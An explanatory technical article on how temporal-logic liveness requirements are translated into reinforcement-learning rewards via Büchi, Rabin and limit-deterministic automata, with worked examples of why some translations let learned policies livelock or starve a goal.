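# Turning temporal-logic liveness requirements into reinforcement-learning objectives, and how learned policies can still livelock

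## Liveness, livelock and starvation, and how an automaton tracks them

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy receives a numerical reward after each action, and the learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Some goals are hard to express as rewards. An operating system must eventually answer every request, and a traffic light must keep turning green for each approach for as long as it runs. Computer scientists call these liveness requirements, meaning that something good must eventually happen or must keep happening. They write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for infinite sequences of events, or as automata, abstract machines that read the sequence and track progress.

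Since 2014, researchers have proposed several methods for turning liveness requirements into rewards or constraints for a learning algorithm. Some are provably correct under certain conditions, and others are provably incorrect. Even with a correct method, training can produce a policy that stays busy forever and achieves nothing (livelock), or one that does useful work while one party waits forever (starvation). Because of how liveness is defined, testing does not reliably catch either failure.

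### Safety and liveness

The terms come from the study of programs in which several processes run at once. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) divides the properties to be proved about such programs into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, for instance that no process ever puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for instance that a program with correct input terminates.

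*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both notions exactly. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops counts as repeating its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Let α be a finite sequence of states, and let αβ be α followed by an infinite continuation β. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β. P is a liveness property if every finite α has at least one continuation β such that αβ is in P.

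By the second definition, no finite log can refute a liveness requirement, however long it is. Suppose a robot must serve station B again and again, and a log covers a million steps without one service of B. The robot could still meet the requirement by first serving B at step 1,000,001 and returning to it forever after. Nor can a log confirm this requirement, since the robot might abandon B as soon as the log ends. By contrast, a log can refute "the robot never hits a wall" but can't confirm it, while the reverse is true of "the robot reaches its charger at least once".

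Most real specifications combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C contain every execution whose finite prefixes can all be extended to executions in P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every execution that is in P or outside C, so the intersection of C and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, every continuation of α is outside C and therefore in L.

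To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity, such as a whole number, that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

### Two stations

A small example shows both failures. A robot stands at one of two stations, A and B. At each step it either serves its current station or moves to the other one. The requirement is to serve both stations infinitely often.

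A robot that moves back and forth forever without serving is in livelock, meaning that it keeps acting but never makes the required progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on learned robot control, uses the word in the same sense and contrasts it with deadlock, in which no one can act. A robot that serves A at every step does useful work, but it leaves B in starvation. That term goes back to Dijkstra's puzzle of the five dining philosophers, who sit around a table and share a fork with each neighbour. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) recounts how two of them can starve the neighbour between them even though at every moment some philosopher can eat.

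These terms are used loosely. *An ASM-based Characterization of Starvation-free Systems* (2017) found no single formal definition of starvation in the literature, mostly informal statements that each process eventually receives service or makes progress infinitely often. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes livelock as an extreme form of starvation, in which a whole group starves and not just one member. For convenience, livelock here means that no station receives service any more, and starvation means that one station does while another does not.

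A liveness requirement is met only if the service happens, but a weaker notion of liveness requires only that it remain possible, and so does not rule out starvation. In the theory of Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, an action is live if the system can still get to it from every state it can reach. Serving B is live in this sense even if the robot stays at A forever, since it could go to B at any time. Lamport objected to a similar definition in earlier work because a waiting process might always be able to get its turn and still wait forever.

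### Writing the requirement down

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted a notion of correctness for programs such as operating systems, which normally don't halt and so can't be judged by whether they stop with the right output. He took two operators from tense logic. F p means that p holds now or at some later time, and G p means that p holds now and at every later time.

Modern LTL builds these from two others, X ("next") and U ("until"). Let w = w₀w₁w₂… be an infinite sequence in which each wᵢ is the set of basic propositions true at step i, and let wⁱ be the same sequence with the first i steps cut off. A basic proposition a holds on w if it belongs to w₀. The formula X φ holds on w if φ holds on w¹. The formula ψ U φ holds on w if φ holds on wⁱ for some i ≥ 0 and ψ holds on wʲ for every j < i. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual, F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G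 φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Four patterns cover most of what follows:

- F goal: the run reaches the goal at least once.
- GF a: at every moment a still lies ahead or is happening now, which amounts to saying that a happens infinitely often.
- FG a: from some moment on, a holds at every step.
- G(request → F answer): whenever a request comes, an answer comes at that step or later.

Pnueli called the last pattern responsiveness. It is weaker than it looks, because a run with no requests satisfies it, and so does a run in which a single answer follows a thousand requests.

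In the two-station example, let a be true at each step in which the robot serves A, and b at each step in which it serves B. The requirement is GF a ∧ GF b. If the robot does not serve a station infinitely often, then from some point on it never serves it. Livelock is therefore FG(¬a ∧ ¬b) with the robot still moving, and starvation of B is GF a ∧ FG ¬b.

The formula GF a ∧ GF b puts no limit on waiting. The robot could serve B at steps 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and spend the time in between at A, apart from one step of travel each way. Both stations would receive infinitely many services, so the formula would hold, yet the wait at B would keep doubling and eventually exceed any bound. Pnueli set aside the question of whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and Lamport remarked that for real programs it is not sufficient to prove that something must eventually happen, because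 one wants it to happen within a reasonable time. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. For "at least one service of B in every 100 steps", a log with 100 consecutive steps without B is enough to show a violation. But somebody has to know beforehand which deadline the robot can meet.

### The lasso

We can refute GF b from a log only if we also know something about the system. Suppose the robot, its surroundings and its controller together have N possible states, and each state determines the next. Within N steps the run must return to an earlier state, and from there it repeats forever. Such a run is shaped like a lasso, with a finite stem that leads into a loop. GF b holds if and only if b occurs somewhere in the loop.

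If the robot starts at A, the livelock run has an empty stem and a loop of two steps, move to B and move to A. The starvation loop is the single step "serve A". If the robot starts at B, the stem is one move to A.

Pnueli used the same idea to show that a computer can decide G(p → F q) for any finite-state system. The method deletes every state in which q holds, then searches the remaining states for an infinite path that starts where p holds. A finite graph has infinite paths only if it has cycles, so any counterexample yields a lasso. Pnueli counted only fair executions, in which no process waits forever while it is able to run, because he could leave fairness to the scheduler underneath the program. A learned controller has no such scheduler. The policy itself chooses which process runs next, so fairness has to come from the training objective.

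To identify a lasso, one must know that the whole state has recurred, including whatever the controller remembers. A robot that returns to A is not necessarily in a loop, since a robot that serves both stations in turn also returns there. If there are unboundedly many states, a run may never repeat one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* mentions livelocks in which agents perform one avoidance manoeuvre after another without ever revisiting an earlier state. Simple repetition is also common. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), on neural networks that steer many agents past one another, reports that agents often oscillate between two positions when the network picks its actions deterministically.

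### What a learner maximises

Reinforcement learning normally takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP). *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, and a label on each state that lists the basic propositions true there. A policy maps the history so far to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Many learning algorithms search only for memoryless policies, which depend on the current state alone.

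Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a random process, and every LTL formula has a definite probability of holding on the infinite run, called its satisfaction probability. A designer who writes a liveness requirement wants this probability to be as high as possible. Standard learning algorithms instead maximise the discounted return or the limit-average reward. The discounted return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards along the run and the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The limit-average reward is the long-run reward per step. A translation from logic to rewards has to ensure that the policy with the best return also has the best satisfaction probability.

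The obvious reward for the two stations, 1 for each service, makes starving B the learner's best policy. A robot that serves only A earns 1 at every step, while one that alternates (serve A, move, serve B, move) averages 1/2. Discounting does not change the ranking. The two returns are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ²), or 10 and about 5.3 with γ = 0.9. Their ratio is 1 + γ, so moving γ closer to 1, the usual cure for a short-sighted learner, widens the gap. Performing n services in a row at each stop raises the alternating robot's average to n/(n + 1) per step, which narrows the gap but does not close it, because each move still earns nothing.

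### An automaton that counts rounds

The reward fails because it treats the tenth service of A in a row like the first service of B. Telling them apart requires memory of which station is due, which a Büchi automaton can provide. The automaton reads the infinite sequence of labels one step at a time, moves between finitely many states, and accepts the sequence if it can take certain transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often.

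An automaton for GF a ∧ GF b needs only two states, "A due" and "B due", and starts in "A due". It stays there until it reads a, then goes to "B due". It stays in "B due" until it reads b, then takes the accepting transition back to "A due". Each accepting transition completes a round, which is one service of A and a later service of B. If both stations are served infinitely often, the automaton never gets stuck in either state and completes infinitely many rounds. If one station is served only finitely often, the automaton eventually stays in that station's state forever.

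This automaton is deterministic, meaning that the current state and the label determine the next state. Some requirements, such as FG a, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. If one accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy FG a, it would take an accepting transition after finitely many a's, because it accepts the sequence of a's alone. After one step without a, enough further a's would lead it to another accepting transition, because a sequence with finitely many steps without a still satisfies FG a. Repeating this forever would produce a sequence with infinitely many steps without a, which violates FG a. The automaton would still accept it, because it would take infinitely many accepting transitions. Rabin automata and limit-deterministic Büchi automata can both express FG a. Rabin automata also have transitions that a run may take only finitely often. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata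 may choose nondeterministically before they enter their accepting part, but not afterwards.

### The product

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), where s is a state of the original MDP and q is a state of the automaton. An action changes s according to the MDP's probabilities and, in the same step, changes q according to the label. Hahn and colleagues label states, while the example labels steps, but this makes no real difference because the state can always record the last action. The automaton adds memory without affecting what the robot can do.

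For the two stations the product has four states:

1. At A with A due. Serving leads to state 2, moving to state 4.
2. At A with B due. Serving changes nothing, moving leads to state 3.
3. At B with B due. Serving leads to state 4 and is the accepting transition; moving leads to state 2.
4. At B with A due. Serving changes nothing, moving leads to state 1.

Adding the automaton lets a memoryless policy keep serving both A and B. Without it, the robot observes only its position, so a deterministic memoryless policy has to fix one action for A and one for B. Of the four such policies, two serve at A, and since the robot starts there, B starves. One moves at A and serves at B, so A starves. The last moves at both and livelocks. On the product, a memoryless policy can serve in states 1 and 3 and move in states 2 and 4. The robot then goes through the four states in order, and every fourth step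 is an accepting transition.

A reward of 1 for each accepting transition, that is, for each completed round, now ranks the two robots correctly. Serving only A earns 0, and alternating earns an average of 1/4 per step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are 0 and γ²/(1 − γ⁴), about 2.4. The table compares the long-run average per step of both rewards for these behaviours and two others.

| Behaviour | Loop | 1 per service | 1 per round | GF a ∧ GF b |
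|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only moves | move, move | 0 | 0 | fails (livelock) |
| Serves only A | serve A | 1 | 0 | fails (B starves) |
| Alternates | serve A, move, serve B, move | 1/2 | 1/4 | holds |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step between serving and moving | none | 1/2 | 1/12 | holds with probability 1 |
| Serves B at steps 4, 8, 16, … | none | 1 | 0 | holds |

The figure of 1/12 comes from two equations. Let x be the expected number of steps until the robot serves the due station if it starts there, and y the expected number if it starts at the other station. Then x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2 + y/2, which gives x = 4 and y = 6. After each useful service the robot is at the station that is no longer due, so a round takes 6 + 6 = 12 steps on average.

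In the last row, the robot with the doubling waits meets the requirement, yet its average reward is zero, the same as that of the robot that starves B. A run with a positive average must contain infinitely many rounds and so satisfies the formula, but a run with an average of zero may or may not satisfy it.

### Where runs end up

When transitions are random, end components take the place of single loops. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in each, such that those actions never lead out of the set and can take a run from any state in it to any other. Hahn and colleagues build on two known facts about end components. Once a run has entered one, some policy can stay there forever and visit every state and action in it infinitely often with probability 1. Under any policy, a run eventually settles in an end component with probability 1.

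The second fact holds because, if a run takes some action in some state infinitely often, each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, with probability 1. So no outcome of a repeated action leaves the set of repeated states, and since the run keeps returning to all of these states, each is reachable from the others. The qualification "with probability 1" is necessary because the coin-tossing robot could toss "move" at every step forever. The probability of n such tosses in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so that infinite run has probability 0.

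An end component of the product is accepting if it contains an accepting transition, because a policy can then stay inside and take that transition infinitely often. The highest probability of satisfying the requirement, over all policies, equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there. When the transition probabilities are known, a graph search can find these components, which leaves an ordinary problem of reaching a target. A learner that does not know the probabilities cannot do this search directly, so it needs rewards to guide it.

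Livelock and starvation can happen even inside an accepting end component. In the two-station product, all four states and all eight choices together form one such component, so the robot is inside it from the first step and cannot leave. The robot that only moves settles in a smaller end component, states 1 and 4 with the action "move", and the robot that only serves A settles in state 2 with the action "serve". Neither smaller component contains the accepting transition. The requirement holds on a run if the part of the product that the run repeats forever contains an accepting transition.

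Rewarding accepting transitions separates these cases, but a learner that maximises this reward can still prefer a policy that is less likely to satisfy the requirement. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. One always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 1/2, the other takes one at every step, and otherwise it never takes one. The first satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 1/2. At a reward of 1 per accepting transition, however, the first earns an average of 1/10 per step and the second 1/2. A learner that maximises the average reward therefore picks the second policy, as does one that maximises the discounted return, for every value of γ.

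## The first translation into rewards, 2014, and the counterexamples of 2018

Well before 2014, control researchers used graph search on the product to compute the best policy for environments with known transition probabilities. They first translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. For FG a, the automaton needs only one state and one pair, where B contains the steps without a and G contains the steps with a. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton. A deterministic Büchi automaton is the special case of one pair with an empty B.

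### Planning with a known model

The next step is to search the product for accepting end components. With Rabin pairs, *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) defines an end component as accepting if, for some pair, it contains part of G and nothing from B. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) turns reaching such a component into a reward whose expected undiscounted total equals the probability of getting there. In effect, a run that gets there earns 1, however many accepting transitions it takes afterwards.

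How often a policy meets a recurring goal still matters in practice, and Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) made it a separate objective in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their example is a robot that must gather and upload data forever, preferably with little time or fuel between uploads. Among the policies that satisfy the whole formula with probability 1, they minimise the average cost per cycle, where a cycle is the stretch between one upload and the next. They point out that minimising the cost per step instead may give a policy with an infinite cost per cycle. This can happen when the loop with the lowest cost per step contains no upload.

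In an unknown environment, a single rare, unobserved transition can invalidate the search for end components, because it may lead out of a supposed component. Finding the best route to a component also requires the transition probabilities. One approach is to estimate a model from experience and plan with it. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014), by Fu and Topcu, does this, assuming that the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible. The other approach is to compute rewards from the automaton alone. The designer has the automaton and can update its state from the observed labels, so these rewards require no knowledge of the environment, and any standard learning algorithm can maximise them.

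### Rewards from a Rabin pair

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) builds rewards from one of the automaton's pairs, (B, G). The learner receives −R₋ for each step in B, +R₊ for each step in G and 0 otherwise, and it maximises the discounted return. A large penalty is meant to deter it from returning to B forever, and a γ close to 1 is meant to make it favour returning to G forever. If the automaton has several pairs, the designer trains one policy for each, then checks which of them satisfies the formula by examining the parts of the product that each one repeats forever.

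They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every policy that maximises the discounted return also satisfies it with probability 1, provided that γ is at least a fixed threshold γ* < 1 and the penalty is at or above a fixed threshold of its own. They conjectured that when no policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, suitable weights would still yield the highest possible satisfaction probability, but they left the question open.

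The two thresholds cannot be independent, as a small example shows. Suppose the requirement is FG ¬c ∧ GF g, so that c may happen only finitely often and g must happen infinitely often. Steps with c are in B, and steps with g but not c are in G. A robot is in a room where neither c nor g happens. The only exit takes one step with c, and outside the robot can do g at every step. Staying in the room gives a return of 0, and leaving gives −R₋ + γR₊/(1 − γ). With R₊ = 1 and γ = 0.98, the second term is 49, so if the penalty R₋ is above 49, the robot maximizes its return by pacing the room forever, which is livelock. For a fixed penalty, leaving becomes optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The proof chooses the penalty before γ, but the theorem allows any penalty above the threshold.

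Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter C. Its moves were unreliable. The action "upper right" moved it right or up with probability 0.4 each and left it in place with probability 0.2. The product had 150 states and one pair. With rewards of +500 and −500, γ = 0.98 and 600 trials of 200 steps, the learner converged to a policy that satisfied the specification.

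The second task was a simulated road network with two traffic signals. Two queues had to stay at or below 30 vehicles from some moment on, two others had to drop to 10 or fewer infinitely often, and one signal phase had a minimum duration. The product had 11,840 states and, again, one pair. A fixed cycle of signals left one queue above 30 vehicles. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model did better but still failed. After further learning on the true simulation, it often satisfied the formula, but this was judged from finite traces, which can't confirm FG or GF. Both automata had a single pair, so neither task could have revealed a problem with several pairs.

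### Two acceptable cells

Hahn and colleagues, whose paper appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in Prague in April 2019, disproved the theorem with two small examples. One has four cells in a 2 × 2 grid. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in the same row carries the label g₀, the other cell in the same column carries g₁, and the opposite corner carries b. The action "rest" leaves the robot where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The requirement is

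[(FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)] ∧ G ¬b,

so the robot must eventually stay in g₀ forever or stay in g₁ forever, and must never enter b.

This is easy to do with certainty. The robot goes once, which takes it to g₀ or g₁, and then rests there. The automaton has two pairs, one for each of the acceptable endings, and the rewards for a step depend on where the robot takes it:

| Cell in which the robot takes the step | Reward, pair for g₀ | Reward, pair for g₁ |
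|---|---|---|
| Start | −R₋ | −R₋ |
| g₀ | +R₊ | −R₋ |
| g₁ | −R₋ | +R₊ |
| b, and anywhere afterwards | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a learner trains on the pair for g₀ and reaches g₁. Resting there satisfies the requirement but incurs the penalty R₋ at every step forever, which is the lowest return any policy can get. Leaving is therefore better for every discount factor and every positive penalty. When the robot leaves g₁, it enters b with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Let v be its probability, from the start, of eventually resting in g₀. Then v = p + (1 − p)(1 − p)v, so v = 1/(2 − p). For the pair for g₁, the same reasoning gives v = (1 − p) + p²v, so v = 1/(1 + p).

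With p = 1/2, both policies succeed with probability 2/3, so one run in three ends in b although the robot could always have avoided it. With p = 0.9, they succeed with probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.53. A penalty for entering b would not help, because the robot in g₁ would still face a choice between a certain loss at every step and a chance of escaping it. A designer who checked the two policies would find that neither satisfies the formula with certainty. If they trusted the theorem, they would wrongly conclude that no policy does.

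The proof fails where Sadigh and colleagues state without proof that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 only if the same pair works in every part of the product where a run can settle. But Rabin acceptance allows different runs to satisfy different pairs. The robot that goes once and then rests uses the pair for g₀ on some runs and the pair for g₁ on others. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, later proved that no other choice of rewards on a Rabin automaton works in general, for discounted or average returns, without extra memory.

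### A safe route and a gamble

The other counterexample from 2018 has only one pair, with an empty B, so there are no penalties. The requirement is G ¬b ∧ GF g, meaning never enter b and visit g infinitely often. At the start the robot can choose a safe route, which meets the requirement with certainty, or a gamble that succeeds with probability p and then allows more frequent visits to g. Hahn and colleagues show that when p is above 1/2, taking the gamble maximizes average reward, and also maximizes discounted return if γ is large.

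The threshold is 1/2 if the safe route earns the reward at every second step, a successful gamble earns it at every step, and a failed gamble earns nothing more. The expected average rewards per step are then 1/2 and p. If rewards start one step after the choice, the expected discounted returns are γ/(1 − γ²) and pγ/(1 − γ), so the gamble has the higher return whenever p exceeds 1/(1 + γ). If p = 0.6, a learner with γ = 0.5 chooses the safe route, while one with γ = 0.9 gambles and fails in 40% of its runs. Raising γ towards 1, as the theorem requires, therefore makes this learner fail more often.

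Here the proof fails at a different step. It uses a state from which the supposedly optimal policy never reaches G, and relies on a satisfying policy earning more from that state. But if no policy can recover from the state, both earn 0 there and there is no contradiction.

In this example a penalty could help. A run that enters b has already failed, so the designer can put all later steps into B without changing which runs the automaton accepts. The gamble then averages pR₊ − (1 − p)R₋. For this to be less than R₊/2, R₋ must be more than 4 times R₊ when p = 0.9 and more than 49 times R₊ when p = 0.99, so the penalty needed depends on a probability that the learner doesn't know.

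Even this remedy is unavailable for pure liveness. Suppose the requirement is only GF g, and a failed gamble leaves the robot in a corridor from which it can never get back to g. The steps in the corridor cannot go into B just because they lack g, since a robot on the safe route, which keeps returning to g, also takes infinitely many steps without g. The automaton therefore cannot register a failure at any single step in the corridor, so a learner in livelock there misses rewards but receives no penalty.

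### Frequency and satisfaction

When B is empty, a policy's average reward is the sum, over all the ways its runs can settle, of the probability of settling that way times the frequency of accepting transitions there. The satisfaction probability depends only on whether each frequency is above zero, not on its size. A learner that maximises the average will therefore accept a lower probability of satisfaction if more frequent accepting transitions make up for it.

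Ding and colleagues' average cost per cycle ranks the policies differently from the average reward, although the two look like reciprocals. A run in livelock completes no further cycles, so its cost per cycle is infinite. Any policy that risks livelock with positive probability therefore has infinite expected cost, and the safe route always ranks first. In the average reward, the same run counts as zero, which enough quick successes can offset. Standard learning algorithms maximise sums or averages of rewards per step, so they cannot directly optimise the cost per cycle.

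The trade arises only if some failure is irreversible. Suppose that B is empty and that from every state of the product some policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1. A policy with the highest average reward then cannot settle in a part of the product without accepting transitions, because it would earn zero there and could earn more by leaving. So it satisfies the requirement with probability 1. The two-station task meets these conditions, because the robot can always go back and serve whichever station is due. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a related class of environments, in which the controller can get from any state to any other. Many real tasks fall outside this class, because robots break things and run out of battery.

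A translation that ignores frequency and gives a reward of 1 for every step inside an accepting end component also fails. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) explains that a policy can settle in a smaller, non-accepting part of the component and still get the full reward. At the two stations, the robot that only moves back and forth would receive 1 at every step, as much as the robot that serves both. The same paper obtains a correct average-reward translation by giving the reward function its own memory.

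Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no pairs to choose between. They also replaced the reward for each accepting transition with a reward whose total does not grow with the number of visits.

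## Rewards from Büchi automata with discounting, 2018 to 2020

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts, and it cannot return to the first after leaving it. All accepting transitions are in the second part, where the current state and the label determine the next state. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues showed in 2016 how to build such an automaton from any LTL formula. In their construction the first part is also deterministic, except for the choice of when to jump to the second part and to which state. These jumps, called ε-moves, change the automaton's state without reading a label.

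No deterministic Büchi automaton can express FG a, but a nondeterministic one can with three states. The automaton can stay in the state "waiting" whatever it reads, or jump to "committed" at any moment. In "committed", every step with a is an accepting transition, and the first step without a leads to a dead state that the automaton can't leave. A sequence satisfies FG a if and only if some jump never leads to the dead state, and any jump after the last step without a avoids it.

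### The jump as an action

The learner can choose when the automaton jumps. Each possible jump becomes an extra action in the product MDP, which changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare this action to a guess about the future. A learner that jumps too early can't undo the jump, but it can make a better guess in the next training episode.

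This would not work for every nondeterministic automaton. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin once, and before the toss the automaton must jump to "heads" or "tails". It enters an accepting loop if the jump matches the toss and a dead state otherwise. This automaton is even limit-deterministic, and it accepts both outcomes, so the requirement is always satisfied. But a policy must choose the jump before the toss, so the best satisfaction probability on the product is 1/2.

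Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every MDP, the highest probability of acceptance on the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the objective. Sickert's construction has this property because the learner can delay the jump, staying in the first part of the automaton until the run has settled in an end component, where the policy controls what will recur. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, point out that jumps are needed only inside such end components.

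A badly timed or missing jump can make a satisfying run count as a failure on the product. For example, if a robot stays forever in a cell where a holds but never jumps, the run satisfies FG a but counts as a failure. A failing run never counts as a success, because any run that takes infinitely many accepting transitions satisfies the formula. A policy therefore does at least as well in the real environment as on the product.

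Because the jump is an action, it can depend on where the robot is. In the 2018 example with two acceptable cells, the robot moves once, sees which cell it has reached, and jumps to the automaton state for that cell. One learner can do this with one reward function, whereas the Rabin method required choosing one of the cells in advance.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata can also be smaller than Rabin automata. For a formula of length n in which no U is inside a G, Hasanbeig and colleagues cite a limit-deterministic automaton whose size is exponential in n, compared with doubly exponential for Rabin automata. In the worst case over all LTL formulas, both are doubly exponential. Size matters because a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair of the product has to try every pair.

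### Ending the run at random

The new automaton alone does not fix the reward. If each accepting transition earns 1, the learner still prefers a risky route with frequent rewards to a safe route with rare ones. Hahn and colleagues solved this by changing the environment, adding a sink state t to the product. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues with probability ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. Only reaching the sink earns a reward, so the learner's task is to reach it.

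A run that would take n accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ. If n is infinite, this probability is 1, however far apart the accepting transitions are. A policy that accepts every ten steps and one that accepts at every step therefore both have value 1. A policy that accepts infinitely often with probability 0.6, and otherwise never accepts, has value 0.6.

The remaining error comes from runs that take some accepting transitions and then fail. They may reach the sink before they fail, and so earn a reward they do not deserve. Let a be the true satisfaction probability of a policy, p its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions it takes before it settles. Since 1 − ζⁿ is at most n(1 − ζ), Hahn and colleagues obtain

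a ≤ p ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

The objective can therefore overestimate a policy's satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so f has a maximum and there is a gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than δ for every policy, no inferior policy can score higher than the best one.

Suppose one policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0.9 and takes no accepting transitions in the runs that fail. Another satisfies it with probability 0.8, and its failing runs each take 100 accepting transitions before they fail. With ζ = 0.99, the second policy reaches the sink with probability 0.8 + 0.2(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), about 0.93, so it ranks above the first, which reaches the sink with probability 0.9. With ζ = 0.999, the second policy's probability is about 0.82, so it ranks below the first.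 But if some policy satisfies the requirement with certainty, every ζ gives the correct result, because a policy that reaches the sink with probability 1 cannot have failing runs.

### The idle loop

This scheme has a problem that the theorem does not cover. Hahn and colleagues trained with methods such as Q-learning, which estimates a Q-value for each state and action. The Q-value is the expected return if the learner takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The learned policy is usually greedy, meaning that in each state it takes an action with the highest Q-value.

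Suppose the product has a single state and two actions, an accepting loop and an idle loop that accepts nothing. Both actions have a Q-value of 1. The idle loop's value is as high because the learner can idle now and accept later, and delay does not lower the value. Since the Q-values are equal, a greedy policy may idle at every step and never reach the sink. The theorem still holds, because this policy reaches the sink with probability 0 and so does not maximise that probability.

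Whatever the two-station robot does next, it can still serve both stations infinitely often, so all eight state-action pairs in its product have value 1. All sixteen deterministic memoryless policies are therefore greedy, but only the one that alternates between the stations meets the requirement. The others end in livelock or starvation, even though every Q-value is exact.

Mungojerrie, the tool that Hahn and colleagues built for their experiments, avoids the trap by choosing uniformly at random among the highest-valued actions in each state. Suppose that this mixed policy settled in a set of states with no accepting transition. It takes every highest-valued action there, so none of them can lead out. The best policy uses only highest-valued actions, so it could not get out either. It would never reach the sink, and the value of those states would be 0.

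For the two stations, choosing uniformly among tied actions produces the coin-tossing robot, which meets the requirement but takes three times as long per round as the best policy. Hasanbeig and colleagues also break ties this way.

### How close to 1 ζ has to be

Mixing needs accurate values, as one of the experiments shows. Its model, "deferred", has 41 states and a single decision at the start. Action a leads into a chain with accepting transitions all along it, but nothing is accepted after the chain ends, so a always fails. Action b leads through a chain without accepting transitions to an accepting loop, so it always succeeds. Hahn and colleagues trained with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each and averaged five runs for every value of ζ.

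When ζ was small, the learned values of the two actions were equal, so Mungojerrie mixed them, and the resulting policy satisfied the requirement with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the learned value of a fell until Mungojerrie no longer treated the actions as tied, and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The learned value of a kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

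By the theorem, b has the higher value for every ζ because it succeeds with certainty, but the difference can be too small to detect. If the first chain had 20 accepting transitions, its value would be 1 − ζ²⁰. For ζ = 0.5 this is 0.999999, which no learner could distinguish from 1 in practice. The value falls to 0.88 for ζ = 0.9, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999.

Hahn and colleagues tried the method on 21 models, including their two counterexamples to the Rabin rewards and the grid and traffic network of Sadigh and colleagues. For each model, a model checker, which is a program given all the transition probabilities, confirmed the satisfaction probability that the learner had found. That probability was 1 for 19 of the models. The models were small, with at most 122 states before the product with the automaton.

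### One discount factor

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening had already proposed a reward for limit-deterministic automata in early 2018. They use generalised automata, which have several accepting sets and accept a run if it visits each set infinitely often. During training the method keeps a list of sets still to be visited. The learner earns a fixed positive reward for visiting a set on the list, which removes that set. When the list is empty, the method refills it with every set except the one just visited. In the two-station example, with one set for each kind of service, a learner that starves B stops earning rewards, as it does with the reward per completed round.

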